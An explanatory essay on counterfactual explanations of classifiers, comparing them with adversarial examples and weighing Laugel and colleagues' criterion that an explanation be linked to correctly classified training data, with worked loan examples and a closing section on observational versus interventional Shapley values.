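# Whether ground truth can justify explanations of classifiers, and the role of adversarial examples

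## Classifiers, labelled data and two kinds of changed input

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might sort loan applications into approved and rejected, or pictures of handwritten digits into the numerals 0 to 9. One popular way to explain a single decision is to show the person concerned a slightly changed input that would have received a different decision. Security researchers also look for slightly changed inputs, called adversarial examples, that the classifier gets wrong. Much the same calculation finds both, so an explanation of this kind may reveal something true about loans or digits, or only a quirk of how the program was built. Researchers disagree about whether ground truth, meaning recorded inputs together with their correct classes, can show which of these is the case.

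### How a classifier gets its answers

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes two classifiers. In the first example, a bank decides on loans automatically. An applicant enters her age, salary, capital, open loans and number of pets in an online form, and these entries, written as a row of numbers, are the input x. The classifier is a function f that assigns x one class, f(x), which is either "approved" or "rejected". In the second example, a postal service reads handwritten digits from grey-scale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. The input is a row of 784 brightness values, and the class is a digit.

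Developers train a classifier on labelled data instead of writing out the rule f themselves. Labelled data are recorded inputs, each paired with its true label, the class it really belongs to. The developers feed part of these data, the training data, to a learning algorithm, which adjusts the classifier's internal numbers (its weights) until its answers mostly agree with the labels. They hold back the rest as test data and count how often the finished classifier misclassifies them. A test error of 1.6% means 16 mistakes per thousand test inputs.

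The true label of a digit is usually whatever careful human readers say it is. What counts as the true label for a loan application is less clear, since a bank's records might show earlier loan officers' decisions or which borrowers repaid their loans. Freiesleben points out that some inputs have no true label. Experts may disagree about them, as with a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9, or nothing like them may occur in the world.

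*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a classifier as a total function, so it assigns a class to every possible combination of values, even one that makes no sense. The bank's f will therefore approve or reject an applicant with minus three pets, which Freiesleben would call a meaningless input, and one with five million pets, which is merely unrealistic. It will also classify an applicant with four pets and an income of €29,000 a year, who could easily exist but is not in the training data.

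Freiesleben plots applicants by two features, salary and number of pets, and draws the decision boundary, the line where the classifier switches from rejection to approval. An applicant with one pet and a salary of €28,000 is just below the boundary and could cross it with €1,000 more in salary or with two more pets. Decision boundaries divide the possible inputs into classification regions, which are connected sets of inputs that all get the same class. In Freiesleben's plot, each class has one region. A more complicated classifier can have many, including small "approved" regions far from any real approved applicant. For this reason, some critics would accept an explanation only if its region also contains a correctly classified training example.

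### Explaining a decision by changing the input

Freiesleben traces the use of changed inputs to explain automated decisions to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They were writing about the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, and noted that a modern classifier can have millions of weights and that an account of how these interact would be of little use to a rejected loan applicant. They suggested telling her instead that she was denied a loan because her annual income was £30,000, and that she would have been offered one if it had been £45,000. This is a counterfactual explanation. The changed input, the same applicant with an income of £45,000, is a counterfactual, meaning an input as close as possible to the original that the classifier puts in another class.

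Wachter and colleagues wanted the applicant to be able to understand why the bank refused, contest the refusal (the bank may have her income wrong), and act, for instance by applying again after a pay rise. Acting on the advice requires more assumptions than understanding or contesting the refusal. Wachter and colleagues describe what would bring a better result "based on the current decision-making model", and the bank may be using a different model by the time she gets her pay rise.

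Counterfactual explanations are post-hoc, meaning they are made after training by giving the finished classifier inputs and observing its outputs, without going back to the training data. Much of their appeal is that a bank can provide them without disclosing its algorithm or its other customers' records. European law has since moved in this direction. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about credit scoring, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it could be appropriate to tell a person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. The court added that merely handing over an algorithm would not be a sufficiently intelligible explanation.

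Wachter and colleagues borrow a pattern from the theory of knowledge, in which q explains S's belief in p if S would stop believing p were q false. Their example is somebody who thinks a person more trustworthy for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief but has no bearing on who can be trusted. Statements of this form, they write, "only describe S's beliefs, which need not reflect reality". In the loan case S is the classifier, so the sentence about £45,000 can be true even if income, at that level, makes no difference to who repays.

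### Changing the input to produce a mistake

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give it a chosen wrong class. One of their digit classifiers had a test error of 1.54%, but it got every digit wrong after changes of roughly 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

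For comparison, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise about sixteen times as strong. The noisy digits were hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. The direction of a change therefore matters much more than its size, and a random search would rarely find the directions that cause errors. They called images altered in these directions adversarial examples. They also found them for photographs, and in one randomly chosen set every altered picture was classified as "ostrich".

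More generally, an adversarial example is an input close to a real one that the classifier gets wrong, usually found by deliberate search. Loan classifiers have them too. Freiesleben imagines an applicant who falsely claims to own two pets, a detail she will probably never have to prove, and gets the loan. If the bank had instead rejected her and told her, truthfully, that she would have got the loan with two more pets, the changed input would be the same.

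### One search for both

The common calculation, in Freiesleben's notation, is to find the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), desired class)

Here x is the original input, which stays fixed, and x′ is the candidate that the search alters. The first term, d(x, x′), measures how far x′ is from x. Minimizing it alone would leave x′ equal to x. The second term measures how far the classifier's output for x′ is from the desired class, which is "approved" for the applicant and "5" for a person attacking the postal service. If the search minimized only this term, it could return any input that the classifier assigns to that class, however far from x. The number λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

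The search usually goes step by step. The program works out which small adjustment to x′ would reduce the sum fastest, makes it, and repeats. Wachter and colleagues raise λ until the output is close enough to the target. They start several runs from random points and keep the best result, because a single run can get stuck. Szegedy and colleagues put their weight, c, on the distance term instead. Their sum equals c times the sum above with λ = 1/c, so the same x′ minimises both.

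*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) still describes variations of this method as the typical way to generate counterfactual explanations. It also draws on their similarity to adversarial examples, storing unfinished counterfactuals from the search and using them as adversarial examples. Researchers disagree about whether this similarity makes the two kinds of input the same thing. Ignatiev and colleagues replace the step-by-step search with exact logical reasoning, which can guarantee a changed decision across a whole set of inputs, but this guarantee, too, concerns only f.

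The true label is missing from the sum, and it is instructive to see where it went. Wachter and colleagues set the search beside the objective used in training, which is to find weights w that minimise

ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ) + ρ(w)

over the training data. The loss ℓ grows as the classifier's output for a recorded input xᵢ departs from its label yᵢ, and ρ is a penalty on the weights. In the search for a counterfactual, the weights are frozen and the input moves. The place of yᵢ, a record of what some input really was, goes to the desired class, which records only what somebody would like the output to be. At no point does the search check whether x′ really belongs there. The training data have no place in the sum either, and they affect the result only through the f that they helped to produce.

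However, the distance d can depend on a dataset. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the changes in all features after dividing each by that feature's typical spread in the dataset (its median absolute deviation). If incomes typically differ from the median by £10,000, a rise of £15,000 adds 1.5 to d. In an experiment on diabetes risk, they also keep values within the range seen in training. Both steps use only unlabelled inputs, so they need no information about, for example, which applicants deserved a loan.

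The results still depend heavily on the choice of d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict first-year law-school grades from earlier grades, entrance-exam (LSAT) score and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. They asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. With a plain distance, the search returned nonsensical values for race, 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it proposed a nonsensical previous grade average of −1.6. The search produced usable sentences only after they rescaled the distance, such as "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score". With race held to 0 or 1, the counterfactuals for black students always changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

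### What a good test score leaves open

Test data come from the same source as training data, so a low test error shows that a classifier is mostly right about inputs of the kind that source supplies. Since x′ may not be of that kind, a low test error does not by itself justify trusting the classifier's output for x′. With 256 possible shades per pixel, there are about 10^1888 different pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, of which the standard collection of handwritten digits contains 60,000 for training.

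The number of possible inputs is only part of the explanation, since a classifier can be right about a great many pictures it never saw. Test error is an average over inputs that nobody chose for their difficulty, whereas an adversarial search looks near x for the smallest change that flips the classifier's answer. If the classifier is wrong at only one nearby point in a billion, the search may well return that point. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image hardly ever finds.

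Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how wide the gap can be with a very simple classifier. It tells 3s from 7s by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding the results, and it made 1.6% errors on ordinary digits. They then shifted every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that every shift pushed the total towards the wrong answer. With 784 pixels, the total moves by 0.25 × 784 = 196 times the average size of a weight. The error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read the altered digits easily. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that classifiers like this are a "Potemkin village", convincing on naturally occurring data and a fake elsewhere. That verdict on what such classifiers have learned may be too sweeping, but the 1.6% error rate on ordinary digits did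 not indicate how the classifier would perform on the altered ones.

Freiesleben expects fewer problems with loans than with images, because a loan form has few entries and they depend on one another in simpler ways than pixels do. Problems can still arise, however. In his two-feature example, the classifier rejects a person with no pets and €10,000 a year but approves the same person with 22 pets. Hardly anyone on that income keeps 22 pets, so the bank could test its classifier on thousands of past applicants without learning whether that approval makes sense. If the search uses a distance that treats adding pets as a small change, it might return the applicant with 22 pets as the explanation. What could show that a changed input found this way reflects more than a quirk of the classifier?

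## The view that an explanation must be linked to correctly classified data

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) argued in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* that a changed input, or counterfactual, is a good explanation only if a continuous path connects it to a training example that the classifier gets right, along which the classifier always predicts the same class. They call such a counterfactual justified, and they see unjustified ones, which lack this link, as products of an artifact.

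### Why an explanation should have data behind it

Laugel and colleagues accept that a classifier gives answers in places where it had no training data, since a classifier that could not go beyond its training examples would be of little use for prediction. But they object to presenting such answers to a person as reasons. They give the example of a physician who uses a diagnostic program along with explanations of its output, and write that an explanation not based on existing medical cases would be "conceptually useless, if not very dangerous".

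Suppose the program rates a patient as high-risk and explains that she would have been low-risk with a slightly different blood value. The physician would naturally assume that this was learned from earlier patients, and might prescribe treatment based on it. But if the training data contain no low-risk patient remotely like this hypothetical patient, the explanation is only a guess, and the physician can't tell that from its wording.

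A post-hoc explainer cannot filter out these guesses, because without the training data an answer of "low-risk" looks the same whether thousands of patients support it or none do. Test accuracy does not help much either. Laugel and colleagues trained two classifiers on two measurements of iris flowers, and both scored 0.78. The first classifier predicted one species in a small isolated square inside the region it assigned to another. The second assigned a species to a far corner of the plot where there were no flowers.

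The doctoral thesis *Interprétabilité locale post-hoc des modèles de classification "boîtes noires"* (Laugel, 2020) explains why the training data should be the standard. Laugel treats the data as representing what the user already knows and trusts. If the classifier classifies a known case correctly, and its prediction does not change anywhere between that case and the counterfactual, the user has some reason to trust the counterfactual too. Laugel adds that the problem affects every post-hoc method, but counterfactuals most, because their main advantage is showing the user a concrete case.

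This argument assumes that the labels in the training data are correct, which Laugel and colleagues admit is debatable. The training example at the end of the path need not have caused the classifier's answer. One could look for the examples that did by retraining the classifier with different labels and seeing what changes, but that is a separate line of research. Laugel and colleagues are looking for known cases that the classifier puts in the same class "for similar reasons", and they take an unbroken path as the sign of this.

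### Paths and chains

Let e be a counterfactual and a a training example that the classifier f gets right. Then a justifies e if there is a continuous function h, from the numbers between 0 and 1 into the space of inputs, with

h(0) = a, h(1) = e, and f(h(t)) = f(e) for every t from 0 to 1.

A counterfactual e is justified if its classification region contains at least one correctly classified training example. A path h(t), not necessarily straight, then runs from that example at t = 0 to e at t = 1 without crossing a decision boundary.

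In a simple example, a lender's classifier uses one feature, income in tens of thousands of euros. It approves incomes from 2.9 to 3.1 and from 3.6 up, and refuses all others. The training data contain two correctly approved cases, at 3.8 and 4.5, and one correctly refused case, at 3.3. The classifier refuses an applicant earning 2.6, who wants to know why.

The nearest income with a different decision is 2.9, so an explainer that looks for the smallest change would return it, meaning that she would have got the loan with €3,000 more. This counterfactual is unjustified, because any path from 2.9 to 3.8 or 4.5 crosses the incomes between 3.1 and 3.6, where the classifier refuses the loan. The counterfactual at 3.6 is justified, because the classifier approves every income from there to 3.8, but she would need €10,000 more instead of €3,000.

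A program cannot check every point on a path, and it can only test a black box one input at a time. Laugel and colleagues therefore replace the path with a chain. An ε-chain from e to a is a finite series of inputs, starting at e and ending at a, in which each input is less than ε from the next. If the classifier gives every input in the chain the same class, e is ε-justified.

The choice of ε can determine whether a counterfactual passes. With ε = 0.3, a chain starting at 2.9 can reach 3.1 but not the next approved income, 3.6, because a step of 0.5 is too long, so the pocket stays isolated. With ε = 0.6, the chain 2.9, 3.1, 3.6, 3.8 has steps of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, which are all short enough, and the classifier approves every point on it. The counterfactual at 2.9 now passes because the chain skips the refused incomes, although the classifier is the same. This stops happening as ε shrinks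 towards zero, but the program then needs more and more points to build its chains.

The example also shows how little labelled data the definition uses. Only the last stop on the chain has to be a recorded case. The other stops can be any inputs, even if their true labels are unknown. A justified counterfactual at 3.6 therefore shows that the classifier treats 3.6 and 3.8 alike, but not that people who earn 3.6 repay their loans. An unjustified answer can still be correct. People earning between 2.9 and 3.1 may be good borrowers (perhaps they are nurses on a secure pay grade), and the classifier would then be right about them even though no recorded case supports its answer. The correct refusal at 3.3 makes the pocket look suspicious, since somebody with a higher income did not deserve a loan, but the definition does not use it.

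One mislabelled record can also change the result. If the data contained a borrower at 3.0 wrongly recorded as having repaid, the pocket would hold a "correctly" approved case, and the advice to earn €3,000 more would be justified. This is why the assumption about labels matters so much, and why requiring only one example is a weakness.

With more than one feature, there are more paths that can connect two regions. If the lender also looked at savings, the pocket at 2.9 might be connected to the main approved region through applicants with enormous savings. It would then count as justified, even though hardly any such applicants exist. The definition also applies only to numerical features. Laugel points out that unordered categories, such as occupation, don't allow continuous movement from one value to another, and drops all such features from the experiments.

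### Testing the neighbourhood of a decision

Laugel and colleagues designed a test called Local Risk Assessment to find out how common unjustified regions are. It estimates how many of the possible counterfactuals around an input x are unjustified, without involving any particular explainer. Unlike a post-hoc explainer, the test requires the training data.

The program first sets the search radius to the distance between x and the nearest training example that belongs to another class and that the classifier labels correctly. There is little reason to search further, since this example is itself a justified counterfactual. For the applicant at 2.6, the example is the approved case at 3.8, so the radius is 1.2 and the search covers incomes from 1.4 to 3.8.

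Next, the program draws many points at random from this area, runs the classifier on each, and keeps those in the same class as the example. In the lender's case, these points fall into two groups, one from 2.9 to 3.1 and the other from 3.6 to 3.8. The program separates them with DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm that, with the right settings, puts two points in the same cluster exactly when an ε-chain joins them. Every point in the same cluster as the example at 3.8 counts as justified.

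The other clumps might still be joined to some training example by a path that leaves the search area. So the program extends the search to the next correctly classified example, at 4.5, draws new points in the added zone and checks whether any of the remaining clumps has grown. The clump from 2.9 to 3.1 has not grown, because there are refusals on both sides of it, so its points count as unjustified. If a clump does grow, the program keeps widening the search until the clump reaches a suitable training example or stops growing, or until no examples are left.

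This produces two scores, S and R. S is 1 if the original search area contains any unjustified point and 0 otherwise. R is the share of counterfactuals found there that are unjustified. In the lender's case, S is 1, and R is about 0.5 because both clumps are 0.2 wide. S would still be 1 if the pocket were a hundredth of that size, as long as at least one of the random points landed in it.

The program automatically sets ε to the largest distance between any drawn point and its nearest neighbour. Laugel notes that a single point far from the rest can therefore make ε so large that all the clumps merge and everything looks justified. The remedy is to run the procedure ten times and average the results.

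### How often classifiers create unjustified regions

Laugel and colleagues ran the test on four datasets. Two are small, one describing iris flowers and the other made of artificial points that form two interlocking half-moons. The other two are moderate-sized tables of real data, one on house prices in Boston and one from the news organisation ProPublica on whether criminal defendants reoffended. For each dataset they trained a random forest, in which 200 decision trees vote on the class. For Boston they also trained a support vector machine (SVM), which classifies an input by its similarity to selected training examples.

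The share of test cases with unjustified counterfactuals nearby ranged from 29% for the SVM on Boston to 81% for the random forest on recidivism. These percentages are averages of S, in which a case counts as affected however small the pocket is. The averages of R were lower, at 6.1% for the SVM on Boston, 7% for the half-moons, 16% for the random forest on Boston and 26.6% for recidivism. R also varied a great deal from case to case, with a standard deviation of about 31 percentage points for recidivism. Many defendants had few or no unjustified counterfactuals nearby, while for some most of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

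Laugel extended the comparison to six datasets and more kinds of classifier. The worst result was on German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, where 93% of the test cases had an unjustified region nearby for both the random forest and XGBoost. XGBoost adds up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before. The figure was 76% for an SVM and 27% for naive Bayes, which weighs each feature separately. The average over all six datasets was 63% for random forests, 54% for XGBoost, 39% for SVMs and 29% for naive Bayes.

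The 93% does not necessarily mean that the classifiers had many pockets, since, as Laugel notes, the affected applicants could all be near the same one. The search area also grows with the distance to the nearest correctly classified example of the other class, so an applicant far from approval is more likely to have a pocket in range. However, the average R for the random forest on German Credit was 44%, so the unjustified part of the neighbourhood was not negligible there. *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning*, from the same line of work, likewise concludes that the choice of learning algorithm heavily influences the risk.

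Forests do worse, possibly because they combine the votes of many trees. A single decision tree sorts inputs into boxes by a series of yes-or-no tests and gives each box the majority class of its training examples. Every box therefore contains a correctly classified example, so a single tree has no unjustified regions. When many trees vote, their boxes overlap, and most of the trees may vote "approved" in an overlap that contains no training example. Laugel suspects that something like this explains the results for random forests and XGBoost, but did not test it directly.

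Laugel also sees a link between unjustified regions and predictive performance, since naive Bayes had few such regions and predicted relatively poorly. The German Credit results do not fit this very well. The thesis measures performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen member of one class above a randomly chosen member of the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On German Credit, naive Bayes reached 0.66 and the SVM 0.64, so naive Bayes predicted at least as well and had far fewer affected cases.

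### Overfitting is only part of the cause

Unjustified regions may come from overfitting, in which a classifier adapts to peculiarities of its training data that do not recur elsewhere. Laugel tested this on the Boston data by varying how much two classifiers overfit. For the random forest, Laugel changed how many tests in a row each tree could apply, and for the SVM, how far each training example's influence extended. As expected, R rose in both cases as the settings allowed more overfitting.

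A smaller demonstration on the half-moons shows how this can happen. With three trees of unlimited depth, a pocket next to one case made up 13% of the nearby counterfactuals. When Laugel limited the depth to 10, the pocket merged with a larger region that contained training examples, and R fell to zero.

But the one-nearest-neighbour classifier has no unjustified regions, even though it is about as overfitted as a classifier can be. It gives every input the class of the closest training example, so it memorises the training data completely, including any errors. The training example closest to an input is also the closest to every point on the straight line between them, so the class never changes along that line. The classifier also gives the example its recorded label, so every counterfactual has a justifying path.

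Taking a vote among the three closest examples to reduce the overfitting can produce unjustified regions. Laugel found some in a classifier of this kind with an accuracy of 0.98 on the iris data. On the half-moons data, R showed no clear downward trend as the number of voting examples rose from one to ten.

This seems to me the most awkward result for the view that justification separates knowledge from artifacts. Laugel and colleagues had already reported it in 2019 and said that the relation to overfitting needed more work. On German Credit, the one-nearest-neighbour classifier had an AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance. Yet all of its counterfactuals would pass as justified, including those that lead to a single odd borrower whose neighbours all defaulted. A lender who wanted only justified explanations could therefore get them by switching to this classifier, despite its poor performance.

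### Where explanations actually land

Unjustified regions can exist without explainers ending up in them. Laugel and colleagues examined whether explainers do end up there with a second test, Vulnerability Evaluation, which they applied only to cases where R was at least 0.25.

For each such case, an explainer produces a counterfactual e. The program finds the nearest training example that the classifier correctly puts in the same class as e. It draws random points from a ball around e that reaches as far as this example, keeps the points in the same class as e, and clusters them as before. If e and the example are in the same cluster, e is justified. If not, the program widens the ball to the next example and tries again, and it declares e unjustified when it runs out of examples. For the refused applicant, a counterfactual of 2.9 would be unjustified. The ball around it reaches up to 3.8,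 but the refusals between 3.1 and 3.6 split the approved points into two clusters, and widening the ball to 4.5 does not join them. A counterfactual of 3.6 would be justified at the first attempt.

The experiments used three explainers. Growing Spheres searches for inputs in ever larger shells around the original until it finds one that the classifier assigns to another class. HCLS moves step by step, within a limited distance, towards inputs that the classifier assigns to the desired class with more confidence. LORE trains a small decision tree to imitate the classifier near the input and uses the tree to find a change that involves few features.

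Between 63% and 100% of the resulting counterfactuals were justified. Laugel and colleagues present this as a failure of the explainers, but most of the explanations on real data were justified: 84% to 100% for Boston, depending on the classifier and the explainer, and 94% to 98% for recidivism. The test included only the hard cases, those with R at 0.25 or more, where picking one of the nearby counterfactuals at random would give a justified one at most 75% of the time. All three explainers therefore did better than chance on these two datasets. The share of justified explanations across all cases, including those with a lower R, is presumably higher.

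The 63% at the bottom of the range comes from the iris flowers and deserves little weight. Laugel and colleagues give the average R for iris as 0.05%, with a standard deviation of 0.04. If those figures are right, no flower can have had an R of 25%, and they would have had none to examine. They may have printed a fraction as a percentage, which would make the average 5% and the standard deviation 4 points. Even then, only one or two flowers in a test set of about 45 could have had an R of 25%.

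The thesis supports the original worry more strongly. Laugel repeated the test with random forests on five datasets, including German Credit and one of online news articles classified by popularity. LORE-I is a version of LORE adapted to return a single counterfactual. The table shows the share of counterfactuals that were justified, again only for cases with R of at least 0.25, and the average distance between the counterfactual and the original input.

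| Dataset | HCLS | Growing Spheres | LORE-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Boston | 86% | 84% | 100% |
| German Credit | 65% | 59% | 100% |
| Online news | 46% | 30% | 77% |
| Recidivism | 91% | 70% | 98% |
| Average distance | 1.38 | 0.90 | 1.46 |

On the news data, 70% of the counterfactuals from Growing Spheres were unjustified. Most explanations were justified on the real datasets in the 2019 paper, but that does not hold in general. On recidivism, the share of Growing Spheres counterfactuals that were justified also fell, from 94% to 70%, perhaps because the thesis ran only the first stage of that method.

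In the last row, Growing Spheres, which stays closest to the original input, has the lowest share of justified counterfactuals, and LORE-I, which goes furthest, has the highest. The lender example shows why one would expect this, since a search outwards from 2.6 first meets the pocket at 2.9. *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning* reports the same trade-off, finding that explainers can reduce the risk of unjustified counterfactuals by giving less local explanations. This is a problem for anyone who wants counterfactuals to be both close and justified, because closeness to the original input is part of what makes something a counterfactual.

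HCLS looks for counterfactuals that the classifier labels with high confidence, but more than half of those it found on the news data were still unjustified. Laugel infers that some unjustified regions have high confidence scores. Looking for high confidence therefore does not ensure that an explainer avoids pockets where the classifier has no data.

The method is also most doubtful on the news data. All the datasets have fewer than 70 numerical features, but that is already a lot for a procedure that has to fill a neighbourhood with random points. Laugel notes that the number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and that DBSCAN may have trouble when there are many. The program also draws the same number of points each time it widens the search, so the points become sparser as the zones grow. A chain may then break only because no point fell in the right place,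 which would make a justified counterfactual look unjustified. A large ε would have the opposite effect. For the two-feature half-moons, Laugel checked several cases and found that R stabilised once there were enough points. The news data would need a similar check to show how far the 30% can be trusted.

### A separate score for distance from the data

A path to a training example can be very long. For this reason, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, a short workshop paper, proposed a second score, which they call proximity. It compares two distances. Let a₀ be the correctly classified training example nearest to the counterfactual e, in the class that e has received. Then

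P(e) = d(e, a₀) / (distance from a₀ to the nearest other such example).

If P is around 1 or less, e is about as close to the known cases as they are to each other. If P is large, e is an outlier. The formula is a special case of the Local Outlier Factor, a common measure for finding unusual records.

In one example with iris flowers, Growing Spheres produced a counterfactual with a score of 0.82, while HCLS produced one for the same flower that scored 12.98 and was far from any training example of its class. Of the counterfactuals HCLS produced for the test flowers, 86.7% scored between 0 and 3, but some reached about 14. In a separate experiment in the same paper, using a classifier with an accuracy of only 0.73, 17.8% of the counterfactuals had no connecting chain.

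Proximity and justification can disagree in both directions, as the lender's data show. The counterfactual at 2.9 is unjustified, but its proximity score, P, is unremarkable. The nearest approved case, at 3.8, is 0.9 away, and the next is 0.7 beyond that, so P is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. An income of 50, or €500,000 a year, is justified because the classifier approves everything above 3.6, but its P is 45.5/0.7 = 65.

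The same goes for Freiesleben's applicant with €10,000 and 22 pets. In that example all approved applicants lie in one region, so a single correctly approved borrower anywhere in it would justify her approval. Logistic regression, a widely used method in credit scoring, always divides the space of inputs into two regions with one flat boundary. As long as the classifier has correctly approved one case, every counterfactual on the approved side is justified, including absurd ones. Ruling those out requires proximity, or some other measure of whether an input is plausible, in addition to justification.

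The proximity score has its own weakness because it depends on just two training examples. If the lender had another approved case at 3.81, next to the one at 3.8, the score of the sensible counterfactual at 3.6 would rise from about 0.3 to 20. Laugel and colleagues say their proposed measures still need refining, and using more than one neighbour would be an obvious start.

### What later work made of the criterion

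Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, soon combined both ideas, proximity and connectedness (their word for justification), under the name "counterfactual faithfulness". The name is unfortunate, since "faithful" usually describes an explanation that is true to the classifier, and here it means true to the data. They tested explainers on two credit datasets. Their own explainer, which searches near the data, did better than its rivals on both measures, but its suggestions were harder to carry out, in that they would move an applicant past a larger share of the other applicants on features such as debt or income.

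However, these credit experiments do not independently confirm that unjustified regions are a problem, because their classifiers were mainly logistic regressions, which have no unjustified regions. The connectedness scores still differed between explainers, and the gaps changed with ε. Since every counterfactual for a logistic regression has an unbroken path to the data, the differences must come from how close the counterfactuals were to recorded cases, which is roughly what proximity already measures.

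*CARE* (2021) goes further and searches for counterfactuals that do well on both scores. To save computing time, it clusters the correctly classified training examples once, in advance, and then checks whether a new counterfactual belongs to one of the clusters. But this check ignores how the classifier labels the inputs in between. With ε = 1, the lender's counterfactual at 2.9 could join the approved case at 3.8 despite all the refusals between them. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still includes "connectedness" among the properties on which it evaluates explainers, but a result under that heading may have little to do with classification regions.

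It is also unclear whether linking explanations to correctly classified data helps the people who receive them. The workshop paper calls its criteria reasonable properties that "a user is probably looking for", and the argument about the physician is not an experiment. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) did test users, and found that they learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones. This is limited evidence against the idea that explanations with more support in the data are always more useful, because plausibility is not the same as justification, and the study used an abstract setting in which people presumably had no store of trusted cases like a physician's. A better test would give physicians justified and unjustified explanations of the same diagnosis and see which ones mislead them.

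Laugel and colleagues conclude that no satisfactory method yet exists for giving post-hoc explanations that are true to both the classifier and the data, and that explainers will probably need the training examples. This would make the post-hoc approach somewhat less convenient. A bank could check each explanation against its own training data before sending it to the applicant, without revealing anyone else's records. An outside auditor who can only submit inputs to the bank's classifier could not do this.

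They also do not claim that a justified counterfactual is safe in every other respect. Laugel says that the criterion is not meant to detect adversarial examples, and in a preliminary experiment on handwritten digits, all the adversarial examples met it. The thesis also suggests that explainers that ignore the training data could instead help developers find faults in a classifier. For a developer at the lender, the unjustified counterfactual at 2.9 would be the most useful because it reveals a region of approvals that no recorded case supports.

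## The view that an explanation answers only to the classifier

A lender who gave only justified explanations would withhold the counterfactual at 2.9 and tell the applicant earning €26,000 that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more. That is true, but she would conclude that a smaller rise would not have helped, when €3,000 would have been enough.

This objection comes from the view that an explanation of a decision is about the system that made it. If an artifact can change the decision, a true explanation has to include it, even if the artifact makes little sense. On this view, an explanation should be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the classifier does. Whether the classifier is right about borrowers is a separate question, which is hard to ask before anybody knows what the classifier does.

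Laugel, who helped develop the opposing criterion, accepts much of this view, writing that post-hoc methods explain "the classifier decision, not the reality it is approximating". Laugel's thesis gives the example of a classifier that tells handwritten 8s from 9s. A person would turn an 8 into a 9 by opening the loop at the bottom left. The explainer Growing Spheres instead returned copies of the original digit with altered pixels all over the image. Laugel suggests that this could be evidence that the classifier has learned an inaccurate boundary. If so, an explainer that returned a well-formed 9 would have hidden the problem.

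However, Growing Spheres draws its candidates at random, so some of the scattered pixels may come from the search rather than the classifier. Running the classifier on a counterfactual shows whether the decision changes, but it is much harder to confirm that every altered pixel was needed or that no closer counterfactual exists.

### Two correlated features, only one of them used

Many explanations do not show a changed input but give each feature a share of the credit for the decision. A popular way to do this borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players, and v(S) is the output to expect from the classifier when one knows only the features in the set S. One then reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the change in v that it brings, averaged over all M! orders in which M features can appear:

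φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

S_R is the set of features that come before feature i in the order R.

The result depends on what one assumes about the features still hidden. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two options. The observational one fills in values typical of people who share the known features. The interventional one breaks the link between known and hidden features, as if someone had set the known ones by hand.

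Suppose a lender's score gives 10 points for each standard deviation of income above average and ignores rent. Income and rent have a correlation of 0.8, so people whose rent is one standard deviation below average typically have incomes 0.8 standard deviations below average. An applicant who is one standard deviation below average on both scores −10.

In the interventional version, income gets −10 and rent gets 0, because revealing her rent never changes the expected score. In the observational version, the result depends on which feature is revealed first. If income comes first, it accounts for all −10 points. If rent comes first, it accounts for −8, because low rent suggests low income, and income accounts for the remaining −2. Averaging the two orders gives income −6 and rent −4. The applicant would learn that her low rent counted against her, although the lender's formula does not contain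 rent.

Supporters of the interventional version call this an error because it violates the Dummy axiom, which requires that a feature that never affects the output get no credit. Their opponents reply that the interventional version has to run the classifier on "impossible data points", such as people with tiny incomes and enormous rents. The classifier had no training data for such inputs, so artifacts can affect the credit each feature receives.

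In this debate, being true to the data means respecting the correlations among inputs. One can calculate the −4 for rent without knowing whether any borrower repaid. Laugel and colleagues instead want each explanation to be supported by a correctly classified example.

Chen and colleagues think the right choice depends on the purpose. For the loan case, they trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict who would default. They then simulated applicants resetting up to ten features to the average, in the order an explanation ranked them. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default far more. This result was close to inevitable, because in a linear model the interventional credit for a feature is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the output falls when that feature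 is reset. The experiment also measured only predicted risk, so it does not show that the applicants would have become better borrowers.

The other case was a search for genes that determine how leukaemia cells respond to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them, so they knew the right answer. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to select one feature from a correlated group and leave out the rest. A biologist wants to find the relevant genes, regardless of which of several equally accurate models was trained. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes that the model had left out.

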